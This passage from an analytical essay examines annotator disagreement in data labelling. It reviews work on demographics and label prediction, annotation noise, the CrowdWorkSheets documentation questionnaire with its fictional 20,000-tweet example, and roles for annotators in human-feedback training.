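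These numbers are close to those in the worked example, where two people agree 52 per cent of the time if they share a group and 48 per cent if they don't. For groups of equal size, this gap in agreement equals the average squared difference between the groups' rates, which is 0.2² = 0.04 in the example. A gap of 3.1 points therefore means that the groups typically differ by √0.031, or about 18 percentage points, in how often they call a text offensive. That is a considerable difference, but it is the largest that Wang and colleagues found, and most attributes will matter less.

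They then asked language models to predict each annotator's label with and without the annotator's profile. Nine of the models had no training on these annotators, so they could not use a profile to recognize someone whose labels they had already seen. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive labels, was 0.587 without profiles and 0.589 with them. When the task was to estimate what share of a group found the text offensive, profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230. For the share of all annotators, profiles reduced it from 0.191 to 0.132.

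Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the expected error for an average of n people into two parts:

E[(ŷ − ȳ)²] = E[(ŷ − p)²] + σ²/n.

Here ŷ is the predicted average, ȳ the observed average, p the average expected from the text and the annotators' demographics, and σ² the variance due to individual differences. Knowing the demographics can reduce only the first part of the error, and for one person the second part is much larger. In the worked example, knowing that someone belongs to group A reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. For the average of 25 members of A, it reduces the error from about 0.020 to 0.010.

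The mathematics is sound, but the measured gains probably overstate how well the models predict labels from demographics. A model without profiles receives the same input for every annotator of a text, so it presumably gives the same yes or no each time, and its estimate for the whole pool is either 0 or 100 per cent. Profiles make the answers vary, which moves the estimate towards the middle and tends to reduce squared error even when the model is wrong about how the groups differ. A control with shuffled profiles, like the one from 2023, would separate the gains due to this variation from those due to accurate demographic predictions.

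Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.673 to 0.680 on the simpler question of whether most annotators found a text offensive. It reached 0.690 when the models also had to reason about how the annotator's group might read the text. With this step, they could tell fairly well which groups gave higher ratings overall, which is better evidence of real demographic knowledge. But they were barely better than chance at telling which texts a group would read differently. Some of the reasoning also relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive language.

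### Disagreement that may be noise

Some of the variation that demographics don't explain may not reflect anyone's perspective. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotators have views before deciding how to combine those views. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

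Most answers were steadier than that. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of PluriHarms requests to be equivalent. On these, 71 per cent of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent differed by more than 30. Still, if three in ten dissenters would have answered differently the next day, their answers add noise to a dataset that preserves them.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but their appendix shows a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and compared the majority labels with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11 per cent, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 per cent figure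 seems to fit only if both sets of flips are counted. A random half of the pool would probably have flipped some labels too.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is also debatable. For each annotator, it divides the variance of scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from severe ones could therefore look inconsistent. The less consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise is biased towards permissiveness, but the filter may be removing people with a more permissive outlook. In that case, some of the flips come from excluding a perspective, which Denton and colleagues warn about.

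Noise is a poor explanation for differences between groups. In PluriHarms, demographics hardly predicted which annotators were inconsistent, and noise that affects all groups equally makes them look more alike. If a fifth of the answers in the worked example were coin tosses, the observed rates of 60 and 40 per cent would come from underlying rates of 62.5 and 37.5. Noise is a stronger objection to treating every individual dissent as a legitimate view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, which takes fairly little extra work. An annotator who dissents both times probably means it, though this test will not catch someone who misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

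The difficulty of an item can affect its label more than who labels it. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) analysed scores for 6,323 written answers about COVID-19 from Ecuador and Peru. The difficulty of the question explained substantially more of the variance in the scores than the choice of annotator did. The annotators were grading correctness, so the finding may not apply to labels for offensiveness. Even when grading correctness, merging the scores could mislead, because some differences between social groups of respondents reversed direction depending on how much the annotators agreed.

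### Lived experience and demographic category

Denton and colleagues can reply that they never equated lived experience with a demographic category. A model that uses only age, race and gender has no data on whether an annotator has been harassed online, so its weak predictions are not surprising.

The reply is fair, but it weakens some of the paper's own advice. "Whose Ground Truth?" says in one recommendation that "annotator demographics may serve as a form of expertise", and the statistics it asks developers to publish are sociodemographic. If experience is what matters, a developer could publish all of these statistics and readers still couldn't tell whether any of the annotators had that experience.

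There is also little evidence that experience predicts labels better. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The models predicted a commenter's verdict from up to five of their earlier comments.

| Earlier comments given to the model | F1 in Henderson and colleagues |
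|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Mentioning relationships | 56.0 |
| Mentioning experiences | 56.1 |
| Mentioning attitudes | 57.4 |
| Mentioning demographics | 58.6 |
| Five most similar to the new post, of any kind | 62.6 |

Experiences were nearly useless as predictors here, but the category covered hobbies, possessions and work, including a comment about owning five cats. These are very different from surviving harassment or knowing a neighbourhood's gang signs. The category was also noisier, since 25 of 100 hand-checked comments did not contain a clean disclosure, compared with 9 for demographics. Munir and colleagues did recruit people for relevant experience, but their experiment was too small to be conclusive. The reply is therefore plausible but largely untested. A person's earlier writing about similar cases predicts their labels better than any of these descriptions, much as the ID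 numbers did for Orlikowski and colleagues.

Weak individual prediction is much less of a problem for the claim that the choice of pool matters. In the worked example, a panel of five from group A would label the comment offensive 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a panel of five from group B. With 101 people on each panel, the figures would be about 98 and 2 per cent. A characteristic that explains 4 per cent of the variation can therefore almost completely determine the final label if the developer recruits from only one group.

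The idea that majority voting mainly silences demographic groups is harder to defend. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". Suppose that a pool of 100 has 20 members from A and 80 from B, with the same rates as before. The comment offends 12 people in A (60 per cent) and 32 in B (40 per cent), so the majority label is "not offensive" and the vote overrules 44 people. The disparity between the groups is real, but nearly three-quarters of those overruled belong to B. If the developer published a separate majority label for each group, A's label would change to "offensive", but the two labels would still overrule 40 people, the 8 in A who were not offended and the 32 in B who were.

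## CrowdWorkSheets and the paper's later influence

Any method of combining annotators' differing answers into one label overrules some annotators, and people who use the dataset later can judge that choice only if the developer has documented it. Six months after the workshop paper, *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) offered developers a questionnaire for documenting such choices. Prabhakaran and his four co-authors on "Whose Ground Truth?" wrote it with Dylan Baker and Razvan Amironesei, and presented it at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

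### From recommendations to questions

The 2022 paper keeps the two layers of the argument in "Whose Ground Truth?", its five stages of building a dataset and much of its wording. The fourteen recommendations became seventeen "considerations", but fifteen of them begin with "Consider", so they are no stricter than before. The 25 documentation questions are new. They make omissions easier to notice than the recommendations did, because readers can see which questions a developer left unanswered in the published form.

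| Stage | Questions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Task formulation | 5 | What do you assume about annotators? |
| Selecting annotators | 6 | Would any perspectives be harmful to include, and how did you screen them out? |
| Platform and infrastructure | 5 | How much did you pay, and what pay standard did you consider? |
| Analysis and evaluation | 4 | Did you look for patterns in the disagreement? |
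| Release and maintenance | 5 | Can annotators withdraw their data later? |

Some questions ask for facts, such as the exact instructions, and others ask for the developer's opinion, such as whether annotators' backgrounds affected the labels. None asks directly how many people labelled each item. The omission is strange because the questionnaire encourages developers to treat splits between annotators as information, and a split of three to seven is much weaker evidence than a split of 30 to 70.

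Díaz and colleagues say more about harm to annotators than the 2021 paper does. Content moderators may have to view violent or sexual material, and non-disclosure agreements often prevent them from talking about it. The questionnaire therefore asks what risks the task posed and whether annotators knew of them beforehand. On pay, they cite a 2021 study of Mechanical Turk in which counting unpaid work lowered the median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83.

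Díaz and colleagues also add two cautions to the call for more varied annotators. Recruiting marginalised groups can become "predatory inclusion", a term also used in research on student debt, if they are brought into a dataset without enough attention to how the developer will collect and use the data. Publishing annotators' demographics can also make them identifiable. The last stage now covers maintenance as well as release, because labels go out of date as slang, legal definitions and medical standards change.

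"CrowdWorkSheets" (2022) corrects one weak point in "Whose Ground Truth?" (2021), which cited Aroyo and Welty's medical experiment only to show that annotators' background matters. The revision adds that the experts' knowledge led them to make errors. But it keeps the claim that activists' labels gave Waseem "better aligned models", which Waseem's scores hardly support.

The 2022 version weakened one recommendation from the 2021 paper, which was to release each annotator's individual answers where applicable. It calls releasing only merged labels "one option", warns that this may lose information, and asks how the individual answers relate to the released labels. Díaz and colleagues do not explain the change, but their concern about privacy may be the reason.

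### An invented dataset of 20,000 tweets

Díaz and colleagues show how a developer might fill in the form by answering all 25 questions for a hypothetical project. The team, platform and figures are all fictional, so the example is not evidence about how annotators behave.

The team wants to label 20,000 English-language tweets on a four-point toxicity scale. It recruits people with experience of online harassment, broadly defined, aims for a rough gender balance and makes sure at least a tenth are over 65. It tells the annotators it expects disagreement and wants their personal judgement. It pays $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets, which should take no more than 15 minutes, so annotators should earn at least $25 an hour.

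At that price, labelling every tweet once takes 500 batches and costs $3,125, and ten labels each cost $31,250. The true cost would be higher. Each batch includes five check questions: one attention check, two repeated tweets and two tweets the team has already labelled. If these count towards the 40, each batch has only 35 new tweets. The team also discards 12 per cent of its data for failed checks. Ten usable labels per tweet would then cost about $40,600, excluding platform fees, pilot studies and payment for the screening questions.

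The example never says how many labels each tweet receives, and ten may be too few. If a share p of the pool would call a tweet toxic, the share observed among n annotators has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.3 and ten annotators, this is about 14 percentage points. Halving it takes 40 annotators per tweet, which costs $125,000 at the basic rate. Comparing groups on a single tweet is even harder. If a tenth of the annotators are over 65 and the platform assigns tweets at random, 35 per cent of tweets with ten labels will have none from anyone over 65. Ten labels per tweet would be ample for comparing the groups' average ratings across the whole dataset, if enough different people over 65 took part. But a developer who wants to know which tweets the age groups rate differently has to pay for many more labels or recruit more older people.

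The team also limits the disagreement it says it wants. Before the main task, it screens applicants with several tweets that its members consider "unambiguously toxic" and rejects anyone who does not label them as toxic. It then discards an annotator's work on any batch where they get two of the five checks wrong, even if they only disagreed with the team about its two pre-labelled tweets.

Some screening is reasonable, since the team does not want labels from careless workers or from people who take part in hateful online communities. But this test, like CrowdFlower's, favours people who think like its authors. A reclaimed slur between friends could look plainly toxic to the researchers and harmless to the people the slur targets, who would then fail the test. The team's reported agreement (κ = 0.25) was measured after it had already removed some dissenters from the pool. The team has to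 disclose this when it answers the questionnaire.

The team attributes the low agreement in its data to many demographic groups that agree strongly among themselves but differ from the majority. Demographics usually explain little of the disagreement in real datasets, so such clear group divisions are rare.

Its answers about privacy contradict each other. The team tells annotators that it has taken steps to prevent anyone from linking their responses to their sociodemographic information, but it releases every response with the annotator's demographics attached, in categories broad enough that nobody is unique. This is useful because outsiders can compare groups, which they could not do under the 2021 advice, but annotators who relied on the assurance would have good reason to complain.

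The team also says it cannot link individual annotators to their responses, and therefore cannot let them withdraw. If the released file has no annotator IDs either, its users cannot tell whether a series of harsh labels came from many people or from one. As with POPQUORN, a few strict raters could then make their whole group look strict.

### Who cites the two papers

*The Consensus Trap*, a review by Sheza Munir, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and six colleagues, cites both papers. They searched seven conferences for work from 2020 to 2025 on how people or models label data, and kept 346 of the 30,897 papers they started with. They cite "Whose Ground Truth?" for the claim that the make-up of an annotator pool shapes the models built on its labels, which the 2021 paper argues but does not measure. Beside it they cite a work on "jury learning", in which changing who sat on a simulated jury of annotators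 altered 14 per cent of toxicity decisions.

The review concludes that the field still fails at "positional legibility", roughly whether a reader can tell what social position an annotator labelled from. It reports that 252 of the 346 papers (73 per cent) concentrate on the Global North and 35 on the Global South, but not how many recorded annotators' positions, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since 2021. Such a count would also have been hard to apply to machine learning as a whole, because "positionality" was a search term, which favours papers that discuss it, and only 18 of the 346 papers came from NeurIPS, the source of more than half of the initial records.

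*The Consensus Trap* also says that developers often use frameworks such as CrowdWorkSheets for show, without disclosing social harm or uncertainty. This is plausible, but the support looks thin. Judging by their titles, one of the five works it cites for this claim presents an archive of AI regulation, and another tests how labelling quality affects users' trust.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) published their completed CrowdWorkSheets questionnaire in an appendix to *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*. In their study, 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Six people labelled each of 30 videos, and three of the six started from a model's suggestions. The researchers cite the 2022 CrowdWorkSheets paper but not "Whose Ground Truth?". They call the framework widely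 used and name one other example of its use, a 2023 fairness benchmark for computer vision.

The appendix includes useful details that a reader might not have learned without the form. All the annotators were Spanish, university-educated and unpaid, and the researchers concede that such a homogeneous group may share a view of what counts as normal.

Other answers show how easily a developer can complete the form without accepting its premise. The researchers told annotators that no criterion was more valid than another, yet they collected six annotations per video to "minimize the bias of each annotator" and select the most "valid" one. They replied "No" and "N/A" when asked whether they had screened out harmful perspectives, but elsewhere in the appendix they say that they excluded people from cultures very different from Spain's, so that annotators and researchers would have similar ideas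 of which footage was too disturbing. The reason was considerate, but the exclusion still removed perspectives from a task about what is normal. The appendix covers the first four stages and leaves out the five questions on release and maintenance.

The same preference for agreement affects the main result. Volunteers who started from the model's suggestions agreed with each other more (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute this to less noise rather than the model's influence, because both groups matched the consensus about equally well. But they built the consensus from all six annotators, including the three who had seen the suggestions, so any shift the model caused in those three annotators' labels would also have affected the consensus. *The Consensus Trap* reports several studies in which people tended to confirm a plausible machine suggestion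 rather than do the work needed to disagree.

Other recent work shares the 2021 paper's concern without drawing on it. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) cite neither "Whose Ground Truth?" nor CrowdWorkSheets. The "Denton et al., 2021" they cite is a different paper, a critical history of the image dataset ImageNet. They also write that the field has no standard way to document the limitations of crowdsourced labels, although CrowdWorkSheets, a questionnaire designed for that purpose, had appeared four years earlier. One omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that the framework was not widely known even among researchers working on the same problem.

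Högberg and colleagues go further than Denton and colleagues, who allow that some questions have a correct answer. Högberg's team argues that developers construct even measured data through their choices of instruments, categories and records. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74 per cent accuracy. A new model trained on the same pixels grouped into five types reached 92 per cent. Which set of labels is right depends on which distinctions people decide matter for landing a rover.

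Another example is a popular dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones. This is a good argument for documenting choices, but it doesn't show that the truth about mushrooms is constructed, because each mushroom is poisonous or not regardless of its label. Högberg and colleagues propose building more than one set of labels for the same problem and reporting how much the results change. This practical proposal doesn't depend on the claim that truth is constructed.

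### Three roles for annotators

A developer who accepts that the choice of annotators matters still has to say why, and the reason affects whom to choose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons in training from human feedback, where annotators compare a language model's answers and developers use the comparisons to adjust the model. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, provide independent evidence, or hold some authority to decide how the system should behave. The table has four rows because it separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views.

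| Role in Coyne's account | Whom to recruit | Why identity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | At most, as a sign of likely agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts, such as harms | People with relevant knowledge | Those exposed to a harm may notice what others miss |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Each group's views should count in proportion |
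| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Being representative is what gives the group its standing |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 is Coyne's main example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. They also warned that their 40 contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect. Högberg and colleagues quote this warning as a reason for more discussion of whose preferences count. But if annotators are there to copy the researchers, a more representative group of 40 who did the job well would change little, so the objection should be to the researchers' decision to use their own preferences.

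Coyne's distinctions also help clarify "Whose Ground Truth?", which gives several of these reasons. When it claims that lived experience is expertise, it treats annotators' judgements as evidence about facts. Its advice to start with the communities that a model will affect could rest on evidence about harms or opinion, or on a right to be heard. A company that wants annotators to apply its written policy is asking them to extend the company's judgement.

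The team in the imaginary tweet project mixes these roles in a way that Coyne calls "self-defeat". It recruits people because their experience of harassment can serve as evidence, but removes those who reject its reading of certain tweets. Removing them makes sense mainly if their role is to extend the team's judgement. Coyne recommends splitting such a task into parts and designing each for one role. The team could ask people who know a community whether a word is a slur there, and ask a representative sample how toxic a tweet must be before a platform removes it.

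The authority role is the hardest to defend. Coyne accepts that a single annotator has no authority over a company, but argues that a random and representative group can have some if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, much as a government can create an independent agency. But such agencies usually have legal protection, while a company can choose the questions, recruit the sample and stop listening when it dislikes the answers. Coyne recognises part of this danger, warning that a developer could use its annotators' authority to shift responsibility for decisions it still controls.

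### Asking annotators where they stand

CrowdWorkSheets asks for one set of demographic statistics per dataset. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues instead asked annotators which parts of their identity had affected their judgement of each text. They adapted the method from the Social Identity Map, an exercise for examining one's own social position. Thirty Prolific workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted passages, tagged them with aspects of their identity and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

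The relevant aspects of an annotator's identity changed with the text. One Black woman tagged gender when she objected to the job advertisement, and ethnicity when she objected to the skincare one. Another first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants. A file that listed only race and gender would not show how either woman reached her judgement.

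The tags were unreliable, though. One participant wrote about people who could not afford luxury products and tagged the passage with her gender. The researchers also wrote the texts to contain obvious fairness problems and asked participants to list and discuss their identities before rating anything. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether identity shaped the judgements or participants cited it afterwards because the form asked for it.

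Some annotators found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit privilege. Others gave answers as short as "Women", which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to hold back. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the task, including the introductory exercises, at £9 an hour. That comes to about £2.40 per text for each annotator, compared with 16 cents per tweet in the CrowdWorkSheets example. Practised annotators would be faster, but a developer could probably afford to use the method only on a small sample of disputed items.
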